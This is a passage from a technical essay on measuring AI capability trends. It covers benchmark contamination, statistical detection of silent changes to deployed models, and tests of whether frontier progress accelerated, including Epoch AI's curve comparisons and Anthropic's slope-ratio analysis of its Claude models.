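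Removing the six also discards most of the scores that connect the scale to older models. MMLU has scores for 102 models from before July 2024, while none of the remaining four has more than 34. Some of the change in spacing may come from losing these scores rather than from removing contamination. Zhu acknowledges that the exercise can't confirm the flags, because the list of benchmarks to drop came from the same audit. Removing other sets of six anchors would help show how unusual the change is.

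### Drift that every benchmark shares

Differential functioning is relative to the other benchmarks, so the joint model, like repeat-sales regression, can't detect drift that affects every benchmark equally. If newer models gained 0.4 less in capability but every benchmark became 0.4 easier for them, C would be 0.4 lower and γ would be −0.4, so C − D − γ and every predicted score would stay the same.

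When benchmarks become easier by different amounts, the data show only how far each one departs from the rest. Suppose leakage makes three equally steep benchmarks 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 easier for newer models. The joint model can treat the average shift of 0.4 as a gain in capability. The benchmark with the least leakage then appears to have become 0.2 harder, and an analyst looking for differential functioning might drop it even though it is the best of the three.

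### Comparing the remedies

Dropping suspect benchmarks is the easiest remedy, and publishing the index with and without them shows how much the index depends on them. Dropping benchmarks works only if the remaining ones are sounder, and it can remove the overlap needed to compare old and new models.

Letting difficulty change over time keeps those links. The analyst estimates a separate γ for each benchmark and period, so a drifting benchmark can still help compare models from the same period. This requires an assumption about what stayed fixed, such as that one trusted benchmark did not drift or that the drifts average zero. Without such an assumption, the capabilities of newer models could take any value. This method also handles answer-key errors poorly, because they put a ceiling on scores, which changes the curve's shape instead of shifting it.

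Private or new questions address leaks directly. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) scores base models on how well they predict newly published text. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) generates new problems, and found that three frontier models were much worse at guessing missing answer options in these problems than in existing benchmarks. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation and grammar benchmark, keeps its test set private, which makes its results somewhat harder to reproduce. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find wrong answers, which matters given the error rates in SWE-bench and FrontierMath. Refreshing a test also creates a new instrument that needs to be linked to the old one. Terminal-Bench 4.0 changed the time and memory limits, repaired tasks and removed saturated ones at the same time, so its scores are not directly comparable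 with those of version 3.0.

Re-running old models under current conditions removes differences in harness, budget and answer key. Epoch AI made a major upgrade to its SWE-bench Verified setup in February 2026, which raised scores significantly. It then re-ran key models and now shows only the new results by default (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*). Re-running doesn't correct for leaks, because the newer models have still been trained on the questions. A current harness may also suit new models better than old ones, and some old models are no longer available.

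Testing old and new models on both the original questions and new ones can distinguish leakage from progress, even when every benchmark has leaked. In a hypothetical example, the old model was released before the benchmark, and all four runs use the same setup.

| | Original questions | Fresh questions | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 33% | 0.30 |
| New model | 80% | 65% | 0.77 |

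The old model cannot have memorised the original questions, so its fall of 0.30 on the fresh questions shows that they are harder. The new model falls by 0.46 more, which is the estimated effect of exposure to the originals. That effect accounts for about a quarter of the new model's 1.79 gain over the old one on the original questions.

This comparison needs the old model because changing a benchmark can also make it harder. Xiao and Cheng found that paraphrasing HellaSwag lowered the scores of clean models by about 21 percentage points because the new wording was harder. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that two recent models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3.1 Pro, lost 13.3 and 15.8 points when familiar coding tasks changed slightly. Without a model that had never seen the original tasks, nobody can tell how much of those losses came from overfitting and how much from harder tasks.

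## Testing the same deployed model again

Testing an old model again separates progress from changes in the test only if the model is still the same. Most people use AI models through an API, an interface to a copy that a company runs on its own servers, and the company can change that copy without announcing it. If the model's score then changes, it can be hard to tell whether the cause was a change to the model, a new test setup or chance.

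*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists further training, quantization (storing a model's numbers less precisely) and a new system prompt among the possible changes to a deployed model. Companies also keep improving the software that runs a model, as OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes. Even an announced update can leave two models with the same name. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card from 6 August, ChatGPT got an updated GPT-5.6 Sol while the coding tool Codex kept the July version.

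### The prime-number dispute

The best-known study of this problem is by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, who compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In their first results, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. (Around the same time, *ChatLog* (2023) was putting the same questions to ChatGPT every day and every month.)

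All 500 numbers in that first test were prime. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor tested both versions on 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". The apparent loss of ability was therefore a change in which answer the model usually gave.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou later tested GPT-4 on 500 primes and 500 composites, and its accuracy still fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June score is close to the 50% that always answering "composite" would get. The March score doesn't necessarily show that GPT-4 could identify primes, because a rule based on the last digit would do about as well. The composites were chosen at random between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5. Calling those composite and everything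 else prime would score about 84%. This shortcut didn't work on Narayanan and Kapoor's test because they had excluded numbers with small factors.

The June version also stopped writing out its reasoning, although the prompt asked for it, and its average answer fell from 638 characters to four. This change matters to anyone who relied on the old behaviour, but it is weak evidence of what the model could do with a different prompt. In any case, the March and June versions were separate dated snapshots, so a capability index would list them as two models.

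### Auditing the interface

An auditor can check whether a model has changed without measuring its ability. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a two-sample problem. The auditor collects responses to the same prompts from two sources, or from one source on two dates, and tests whether both sets could have come from the same distribution.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, made such checks cheap enough to run every hour. They send the letter "x" and request one token (a word or part of a word) in reply, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These log probabilities vary a little even between identical requests, partly because a server processes each request in a batch with others. Chauvin and colleagues therefore average them over many requests on each date and compare the averages with a permutation test. The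 test pools the requests from both dates, repeatedly splits them at random, and counts how often a random split gives a difference as large as the one between the dates.

They monitored 189 endpoints, each a model offered by a particular host, and flagged 37 suspected changes in a little over four months. All but three involved open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. None of the suspected changes were at the 19 OpenAI endpoints. No host confirmed a specific change, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

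A detected change isn't necessarily a drop in quality. On one endpoint the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the equality test to unofficial resellers of model access, warns that finding no change doesn't certify faithful serving, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

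### A developer's account of a drop in quality

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. One sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour after a routine change in how the company spread traffic across servers. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem. The company blames this partly on its reliance on noisy evaluations and partly on Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes.

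The routing was also "sticky", meaning that if one of a user's requests went to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. One tester could have had a badly affected run while another saw nothing wrong, so the average rate of 0.8% is a poor estimate of the rate in any single run.

In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a new round of complaints to three changes in its coding tool, Claude Code: a lower default reasoning effort, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and an added instruction to be brief. By removing lines from the system prompt one at a time, Anthropic found that the brevity instruction caused a 3% drop on one evaluation. The API was unaffected, so a tester using Claude Code could have found a decline that a tester using the API would not.

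### Comparing answers in pairs

Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly in one month (80%) and 148 in the next (74%). If the two runs are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 200 + 0.74 × 0.26 / 200) = 0.042

The six-point drop is 1.43 standard errors (p = 0.15), which is weak evidence of a change. But both runs used the same questions, so the tester can compare the answers one by one.

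| | Correct in second run | Wrong in second run |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in first run | 142 | 18 |
| Wrong in first run | 6 | 34 |

Only 24 answers changed between right and wrong, and 18 of those changes were for the worse. If the model were the same, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would then have a probability of 0.023. (This is the exact version of McNemar's test.) The standard error of the drop is

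√(18 + 6 − (18 − 6)² / 200) / 200 = 0.024

The 95% interval for the drop is 1.3 to 10.7 points, compared with −2.2 to 14.2 when the runs count as independent.

The p-value depends on how many answers got worse and how many got better, not just on the two scores. If 30 had got worse and 18 had got better, the scores would still be 80% and 74%, but the p-value would be 0.11.

Matching the questions also prevents the simpler mistake of reading a change in the test set as a change in the model. In April 2026, some users took lower benchmark results as confirmation that Claude Opus 4.6 had deteriorated. Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers* reports that the researcher Paul Calcraft found the results came from different sets of tests and differed only slightly on the tests the sets shared.

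### How much do repeated runs vary?

The paired test assumes that answers change independently. If they do, 24 changes between two runs imply that single-run scores vary with a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. If repeated runs in an ordinary week vary much more than that, something such as an overloaded server is affecting many answers at once, and the paired test will understate the uncertainty in the difference between runs.

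The tester can then estimate the noise from whole runs. Suppose five runs in the first month average 80%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between a new run and that average has a standard error of 2 × √(1 + 1/5), or 2.2 points. A new score of 74% is 2.7 standard errors below the average, but the p-value is about 0.05 because the noise estimate comes from only five runs.

Small drops take many runs to detect. With a standard deviation of 1.7 points, a tester needs about twelve runs at each date for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point drop at the 5% level. When Anthropic's routing bug affected 0.8% of requests, it could have lowered an 80% score by at most 0.6 points, even if every misrouted answer was wrong. Detecting a drop that small would take over a hundred runs at each date. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes a public tracker that runs 50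 coding tasks a day. On that tracker, a change must reach 13.8 points to be significant in one day's results, or 4.8 points in a week's.

The time of day may matter too. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for about three months. They found no long-run drift (p = 0.303), using standard errors that allow for correlation between neighbouring measurements. But they did find daily and weekly cycles, which together moved the average score over a range of 14% of the scale. They attribute about 20% of the variance to these cycles. (The amplitudes they list imply nearer 10%, because the variance of a sine wave is half its squared amplitude.)

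Some researchers suggest that providers may save computing power when servers are busy, though they have no direct evidence of this, and Anthropic denies doing so with Claude. Chauvin and colleagues tested the same version of GPT-4o over an overlapping period and found no change, but their method compares one day's requests with the next day's, so it would average out most of a daily cycle. Testing at varied times of day avoids mistaking such a cycle for drift.

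*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia et al., 2026) ran about 100 everyday tasks on 16 models, most of them daily, for two weeks in August 2026. The rankings kept changing, but no model had a consistent trend. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues think models may be both improving and degrading after release, but chance could explain much of this. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, for example, averaged 73% and 72%, a difference of about one answer per run. In an earlier trial, GPT-5.6 Sol's score dipped slightly two days before OpenAI announced changes to the model. The timing is suggestive, but tracking many models for many days will turn up some dips by chance.

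### Many looks at the data

A tester who checks an unchanged model every week at the 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the checks are independent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of checks. With 52 checks, a result counts as a detection only if its p-value is below 0.001, so the p-value of 0.023 in the paired example would not count.

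Chauvin and colleagues had roughly 375,000 hourly comparisons, so they flagged a change only if the difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

Judging each check separately against such a strict threshold makes it easy to miss a small drop that persists. Control charts track measurements over time, and one type, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up evidence from successive tests. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) applies this kind of online change detection to AI models, to detect a shift quickly while limiting false alarms.

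To look for a decline, the tester first calculates z, the number of standard errors by which a score falls below the baseline. The running sum S is then

new S = max(0, old S + z − 0.5)

Subtracting 0.5 each time stops ordinary noise from building up, and the minimum of zero stops a run of good scores from offsetting a later decline. The tester investigates when S passes 4. In this invented example, the baseline is a well-measured 80% and a single run has a standard error of 2 points.

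| Week of | Runs | Average score | Standard error | z | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | 1 | 79% | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 9 March | 4 | 78.5% | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 27 April | 1 | 77% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 4 May | 1 | 78% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 22 June | 4 | 77.5% | 1.0 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

The sum passes 4 in June, even though no single score is three standard errors below the baseline, the usual limit on a simpler control chart. If the model is unchanged and the errors are independent, a limit of 4 on the sum gives a false alarm about once in 340 tests on average.

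The method works with uneven dates because an unchanged model has the same expected score after a week or a year. Dividing by each test's standard error puts large and small tests on one chart. Long gaps make it harder to date a change. Here the sum was last at zero in early March, so the decline probably began after that. Several runs on one afternoon share that afternoon's conditions, so the tester should spread them out or count them as one.

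### Frozen models as controls

When the chart signals a change, the tester can re-run the benchmark on other models that have stayed fixed. The likely cause is the test setup if their scores have moved by a similar amount, or the original model or the software serving it if only that model's score has moved.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, used unchanged models to measure drift in human judges. They studied 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of votes rating both answers as bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. This share also rose among votes from the same people, so a change in who was voting does not fully explain the increase.

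A monthly correction estimated only from other models' pairs reduced the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. In 2024, the share of decisive votes that went to the stronger model had no trend. Comparisons between models were therefore much more stable than absolute verdicts.

An index maker can apply the same correction to a benchmark. Suppose a frozen model scores 60% in January and 66% under the October setup. Its capability hasn't changed, so the rise of 0.26 in log-odds is an estimate of instrument drift. If the benchmark's best score rose from 70% to 80% over the same months, a gain of 0.54 in log-odds, subtracting the drift leaves 0.28 as progress.

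One control gives a rough correction. With 200 questions and 24 changed answers, the estimated drift has a standard error of about 0.10, and any error in that estimate carries over directly to the index. Several controls are better, preferably close in capability to the models being compared, because a new harness can help some models more than others. Frozen controls still can't detect contamination in newer models.

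Keeping a control model unchanged also takes some effort. A dated model name refers to the same model over time only if the provider keeps its promise not to change it, and most of the changes that Chauvin and colleagues suspected were in open-weight models run by third-party hosts. The safest control is a downloaded model that the tester runs with the same software each time.

If a deployed model hasn't changed, the index should include the average of its retests as one entry. The spread of those retests helps determine how much weight to give single scores elsewhere. A model that has changed should enter as a new model with its own date, so GPT-5.6 Sol needs separate entries for July and August. If nobody announced the update, it can still be dated to the period between the last test of the old version and the first test of the new one.

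A temporary fault doesn't justify a new entry. Scores affected by Anthropic's routing bug measure a broken service, so the tester should repeat those tests after the repair. The tester also shouldn't split a model's record after every alarm, because each false alarm would create an entry for a model that never existed and leave fewer scores for the real one.

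## Fitting the trend and testing for acceleration

The index has one point per model, giving its value and release date, and most points are well below the best model of the time. Epoch AI's analysis of the ECI trend covered 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, and only 17 of them scored higher than every earlier model. To estimate how fast the frontier is moving, one must first decide which points to fit.

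### Which models go into the series

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses four rules to prepare its data. Gemini 3 Pro raised the record from 150.3 to 154.0 on 18 November 2025, and the last column shows what each rule would select from that month.

| Rule | What the series contains | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Records at release | Each model that beat all earlier ones | Gemini 3 Pro (154.0) |
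| Named releases | Main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, record or not | Gemini 3 Pro (154.0) and Claude Opus 4.5 (149.9), among others |
| Daily maximum | The best value so far, on every day | 150.3 up to the 17th, then 154.0 |
| Daily interpolation | A straight line from each record to the next | 152.5 on the 1st, rising to 154.0 on the 18th |

Epoch AI added interpolation because frequent releases can look like fast progress. Suppose capability grows by 15 points a year and every new model sits on that trend line. If a model comes out every six months, the daily maximum is on average three months out of date, so it is 3.75 points too low. With monthly releases it is only 0.6 points too low. If the industry moved from half-yearly to monthly releases over one year, the daily maximum would gain about 18 points that year instead of 15, with no change in the underlying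 pace. Interpolation avoids this, but it requires the next record, so the series always stops at the latest one.

A busy period also puts more points into a series of records, and ordinary least squares then pays more attention to that period. (Epoch AI also scores its curves day by day, partly to stop this from happening.)

Record values also tend to be too high, because luck helps a model set a record, and the excess grows with the number of models competing. A constant excess would raise the line without changing its slope. But if each estimate had a standard error of two points and the number of serious competitors grew from five to twenty in a year, the index would gain 1.4 points from luck alone.

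A record score that is too high by chance can also hide later progress. Epoch AI puts the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 125.8, with a 90% interval from 114.6 to 132.7, and the June version at 121.9. The March score remained the record for almost a year, until Claude 3 Opus passed it by 0.8 points. If GPT-4's true score was nearer 122, some of that apparent standstill was noise.

One remedy is to split the benchmarks in half, use one half to pick the record holder, and take its value from the other. That value is then mostly free of the luck that made the model the record holder. Many models have too few scores for this.

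### A straight line and a bent one

The simplest trend is a straight line through the records:

index = a + b × t

where t is time in years and b is the growth rate. On their own scale, Ho and colleagues get a growth rate of 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. That is about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. By their conversion to METR's time horizons, it means a doubling roughly every four months. (Their main text says five months, but the calculation in their footnote gives four.)

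They also extrapolated from what was known in September 2024, and the forecast was slightly too low for the following year. Every model that set a record after that date was a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

To look for a change of pace, an analyst can let the line bend once:

index = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − k)

The last term is zero until date k, so growth is b before the bend and b + c after it. A computer tries many values of k and keeps the one with the smallest sum of squared errors. Ho and colleagues place the bend in spring 2024 (April in their text, March in a figure caption). Growth was 0.352 units per year before the bend and 0.689 after, a ratio of 1.95, just short of the factor of two they had set as the threshold for an acceleration.

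Epoch AI ran much the same analysis on the 17 ECI records. The best-fitting of 5,000 candidate dates was 8 April 2024, with growth of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. Resampling the data gave a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one, and an interval of March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. The same method applied to METR's time horizons found a smaller speed-up, of 40%, in October 2024.

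Ho and colleagues found slopes equivalent to 8.4 and 16.4 ECI points a year, very close to Epoch AI's. This agreement shouldn't count as independent confirmation, because both analyses use Epoch AI's collection of scores.

The earlier rate, 8.3 points a year, averages a rapid rise, a year with no records and a period of almost no growth. Only six of the 17 records come before the bend, and four of those fall within fourteen weeks, from December 2021 to March 2022, when the index rose by 14.6 points. The other two are GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Epoch AI advises caution about values from before 2023, although it says that leaving those models out doesn't change its conclusions much.

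A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it has more parameters to adjust. Epoch AI therefore compared the two with criteria that penalise extra parameters. One of them, the Akaike information criterion (AIC), is

AIC = n × ln(RSS / n) + 2p

where n is the number of points, RSS the sum of squared errors and p the number of parameters. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces the 2 with ln n. Lower is better for both. Epoch AI did not try a smooth curve in this analysis, but its table of scores has everything needed to fit one, and the middle row below does so.

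| Curve | Parameters | AIC | BIC | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 48.8 | 50.4 | 11 throughout |
| Quadratic | 3 | 46.1 | 48.6 | 6 at the start, 16 at the end |
| Line with one bend | 4 | 43.6 | 47.0 | 8.3, then 15.5 |

Epoch AI converts the AIC gap between the first and last rows into an evidence ratio of 13.5 in favour of the bend. But with only 17 points, AIC penalises complicated curves too little, and the standard small-sample correction reduces the ratio to about 4. The corrected ratio between the bend and the quadratic is only 1.6. The evidence that growth was faster at the end than at the start is fairly good, but there is almost no evidence on whether the growth rate rose within a few months or gradually over four years.

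### Breaks that aren't there

The analyst picks the date of the bend after seeing the data, which makes any bend look more convincing than it is. If the analyst had chosen 8 April 2024 in advance, the change of slope in the ECI records would have a p-value of about 0.007. Treating the date as one more fitted parameter raises the p-value to about 0.03. Even that figure is rough, because a date found by searching doesn't behave like an ordinary parameter and the calculation assumes that the errors of successive records are independent.

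Simulation is a better guide because it tests the whole procedure, including the search, on cases where the answer is known. Ho and colleagues generated artificial histories in which capability growth sped up at a known date while the difficulty of new benchmarks rose linearly. They turned these histories into noisy benchmark scores and fitted their joint model to the scores. They then fitted a bent line to the resulting records and counted a detection whenever the ratio of the slopes passed a threshold.

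With moderate noise and all models speeding up, this approach detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Of the factors varied, noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter of them did. Surprisingly, the size of the acceleration made little difference.

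The procedure raised a false alarm in 38% of test histories that had no acceleration. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the record.

A procedure that raises a false alarm in more than a third of histories without an acceleration will naturally also be quick to raise an alarm when there is one. If an analyst initially thinks there is a one in five chance of an acceleration, and the procedure never misses one, an alarm should raise that chance to only about 40%. Ho and colleagues call the method fairly ad hoc and recommend it for flagging possible accelerations that then need other evidence. A higher threshold, or a rule that the bend must persist for some months, would reduce false alarms but delay the warning.

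### Eight curves judged on later scores

Epoch AI's April 2026 test avoids part of this problem by measuring how well each curve predicts scores that were not used to fit it. A curve that bends to follow noise will usually predict those scores badly.

The test uses four measures of capability. The first two are the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The third is a mathematics index that Epoch AI built by applying item response theory to individual questions from FrontierMath, MATH Level 5, the mock AIME and MathArena. The fourth is a similar index built from the second version of WeirdML, the machine-learning benchmark. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure under each of the four selection rules.

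| Curve | Formula | What happens to growth |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and for the rest | Constant within each group, with a possible jump between them |
| Line with at most one break | BIC decides whether there is a break | Constant, or changes once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but more and more slowly |
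| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises at a pace that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + b × e^(ct) | Rises by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at date t₀ |

(METR's horizons are already in logarithms, so an exponential curve there means that the doubling time itself keeps shrinking.)

The procedure uses an expanding window. For the ECI, it first fits every curve to the models released up to June 2024 and measures how far each curve's predictions miss the later scores. It then adds one more observation, refits every curve, and repeats this to the end of the data. Epoch AI recorded the errors over several horizons but decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their six-month errors. Deciding in advance matters because an analyst who picked the horizon afterwards could probably find one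 that suited a favourite curve.

Several curves usually scored similarly, so Epoch AI checked how easily the top-ranked curve would change. It dropped one observation at a time (or, for the daily series, one continuous tenth of the data) and ranked the curves again. Any curve that overtook the original leader in at least 5% of these trials joined the set of best performers. In a series with fewer than twenty records, a curve can join the set because of one influential model. Epoch AI describes the check as approximate and doesn't present it as a formal test.

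Growth on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index had clearly sped up relative to a single line fitted from 2023 onwards. Separating reasoning models from the others did best across the three. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump over the others and then improved about two to three times as fast. The three findings are not independent, because the ECI also includes mathematics benchmarks such as FrontierMath and the mock AIME.

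A single straight line predicted best on WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on working under such tight limits. Another possible explanation is that the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so any break would be hard to detect.

The winning curve also benefited somewhat from hindsight. Epoch AI put the reasoning split on its list in 2026, knowing how reasoning models had turned out, and few forecasters would have proposed that curve in 2023. Cross-validation does not remove this advantage, because it withholds later scores only during fitting, and the people choosing the curves have already seen those scores.

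The test also can't identify a single growth rate, because several other accelerating curves did well on each measure. These curves are nearly the same over the past but diverge in the future. The hyperbola reaches infinity at a definite date, while the reasoning split continues at a constant rate indefinitely.

The test also can't identify what caused an acceleration. Within a few months, developers began to use more computing power when a model answers, to rely more on reinforcement learning (training by reward for successful answers) and to have models write out long chains of reasoning. These changes came so close together that a dated series can't separate their effects. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover mathematics and programming, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Progress in other subjects may not have sped up as much.

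### Anthropic's slope ratio

Anthropic applies a version of the bent line to its own models, using its internal index, the AECI. It keeps only the best setting of each model, and only models that beat Anthropic's previous record. It then splits the series at a chosen model, fits a line to each part, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. It repeats this with the split at each of the three models before the newest, to avoid depending on a single breakpoint.

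For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the ratio came out anywhere from 1.86 to 4.3. Much of that range is simple arithmetic. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 gives the earlier line, fitted to eight models up to Claude Opus 4.6, a slope of 13.6 points a year, and it puts Mythos Preview 5.8 points above that line. If the 5.8 points were a single jump, the ratio would be roughly

ratio = 1 + jump / (old rate × time since the breakpoint)

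| Breakpoint | Time before Mythos Preview | Growth at the old rate | Growth with the jump | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61 days | 2.3 | 8.1 | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 134 days | 5.0 | 10.8 | 2.2 |
| A model one year earlier | 365 days | 13.6 | 19.4 | 1.4 |

Anthropic's fitted ratios for the first two breakpoints, 4.3 and 1.86, follow the same pattern: the same jump implies that the pace more than quadrupled or less than doubled, depending on where the later line begins. With the latest breakpoint, that line depends on little more than two models and the gap between their release dates. Anthropic was using Mythos Preview internally from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Using that date for Mythos Preview, while keeping the release date for Opus 4.6, would shorten the gap from 61 days to 19 and more than triple the slope.

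Whether a jump of 5.8 points could be chance depends on the error bars. Anthropic's published 95% interval for Mythos Preview is about 6.7 points wide, which would make the jump more than three standard errors. But Anthropic computes its intervals by resampling benchmarks, which probably makes them about half as wide as they should be. With an interval twice as wide, the jump is about 1.7 standard errors, which would not be unusual for a single model.

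Anthropic checked for false alarms by refitting the index as of each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend at its release. This is the right kind of check for a method that always tests the latest model, but the card gives no figures for it.

Opus 4.7 followed nine days after Mythos Preview and was only 1.0 point above the old line, well within the noise. It never entered the slope ratio because a frontier series includes only record-setting models, and it didn't beat Mythos Preview. The ratio therefore won't reflect a return to the old trend until some model sets a new record.

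The jump has several possible explanations besides faster research. Todd suggests that it might be a fluke, that Anthropic might have been catching up with its rivals, or that the company might have increased its training compute by an unusually large amount that it can't repeat. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a much bigger model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, also credits the model's size, and adds that Anthropic probably tested it after a longer delay than other models. Anthropic attributes the gains to human research and says it interviewed the people involved to confirm this.

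The public index gives some support to the catching-up explanation. Todd cites an outside conversion that put Mythos Preview at about 161 on Epoch AI's scale, close to the 160 that Epoch AI's post-2024 trend line gives when extended to April 2026. By that estimate, the model was roughly on the industry's trend, though far above Anthropic's.

(Todd also relays that Anthropic had set the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130, the October 2024 one instead of the June one. On Epoch AI's December 2025 values, that mistake would stretch all distances by 26%. Growth rates would be too high by the same factor, but the ratio between two of them would not change. The September 2026 card uses the June version.)

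### What the next Claude models showed

A lasting change of pace and a single jump lead to different predictions for the next model. Claude Mythos 5 came out 63 days after Mythos Preview, which Anthropic by then put at 158.9. At the old rate, Mythos 5 should have scored 161.3. At the rate implied by the ratio of 1.86, it should have scored about 164, and at the rate implied by 4.3, about 170 or 171. It scored 161.29, with an interval from 157.3 to 165.4. This result is hard to reconcile with a lasting quadrupling of the rate, but it is still compatible with a doubling.

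The September card, for Claude Mythos 5.1, has values for three models. Anthropic refits the whole index for every card, so Mythos 5 has different values in the two cards.

| Card | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 158.91 | 161.29 | | |
| September 2026 | | 159.46 | 160.73 | 161.98 |

Growth rates should always come from a single edition of an index. In the September card, the gain from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 is 2.5 points in 84 days, or 11 points a year. Taking each model's value from its own launch card instead gives a gain of only 0.7 points, or 3 points a year, which could lead someone to report that progress had nearly stopped.

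Adding up the gains within each card gives 4.9 points in the 147 days from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.1, or about 12 points a year. A lasting rise to 1.86 times the old pace would have given nearly 12 points in those 147 days. Anthropic concludes that Mythos Preview was a one-time event that moved the trend line upwards without making it steeper. The point estimates fit that conclusion well, but the intervals are wide enough to allow a smaller lasting speed-up.

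### The public frontier up to December 2026

The public record is now 174, the ECI that Bogaart and colleagues report for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026. We can use it to test the three curves fitted to the 17 records, which all date from November 2025 or earlier. Extended to mid-November 2026, the straight line gives 161.5, the line with one bend gives 169.5, and the quadratic gives 171.

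The straight line missed by more than 12 points, which is much better evidence of acceleration than its worse fit to the old data. The other two predictions were somewhat low. The bent line missed by 4.5 points, but that doesn't rule it out, because a slope of 18 points a year, the top of Epoch AI's interval, would have reached 176. Some of the difference might also come from the new fitting method Epoch AI adopted during the year.

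The scores of the two models that anchor the scale don't change when the index is re-estimated, so they are the safest basis for calculating the current growth rate. GPT-5, fixed at 150, came out in August 2025, and the frontier has gained 24 points in the fifteen or so months since, or 19 points a year. Epoch AI points out that such a figure means nothing on its own, and that only changes in slope show whether progress has sped up or slowed down. That comparison is valid only if a point is worth the same in both periods.

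The public index gives only weak evidence that growth has sped up again since GPT-5, because the size of the increase depends on which model the earlier period starts from. The two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and GPT-5, are 20 points apart, which works out at 17.7 points a year. Growth since GPT-5 is only 7% faster than that. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't hold the record when it came out. Gemini 1.5 Pro, released a month earlier, has a higher score of 132.3 in Epoch AI's December 2025 table. If the earlier period starts from Gemini 1.5 Pro, its rate is 14.7 points a year and the increase is 29%.

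METR's estimate for Anthropic's internal index is much higher, with growth 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Mythos Preview jump falls in that period and would account for part of the speedup. A 5.8-point jump spread over about thirteen months gives a ratio of 1.4 if one compares the endpoints, or nearly 1.6 if one fits a line.

Unreleased models may account for some of the rest. According to thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR put the acceleration of AI research inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, possibly as much as 3. That estimate refers to an internal model called Model 4, whereas Mythos 5.2 is a variant of Model 3. A series dated by public release omits such models until they come out, so if companies hold their best models back for longer, the public frontier will understate the growth inside those companies.

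## Testing whether successive changes are independent

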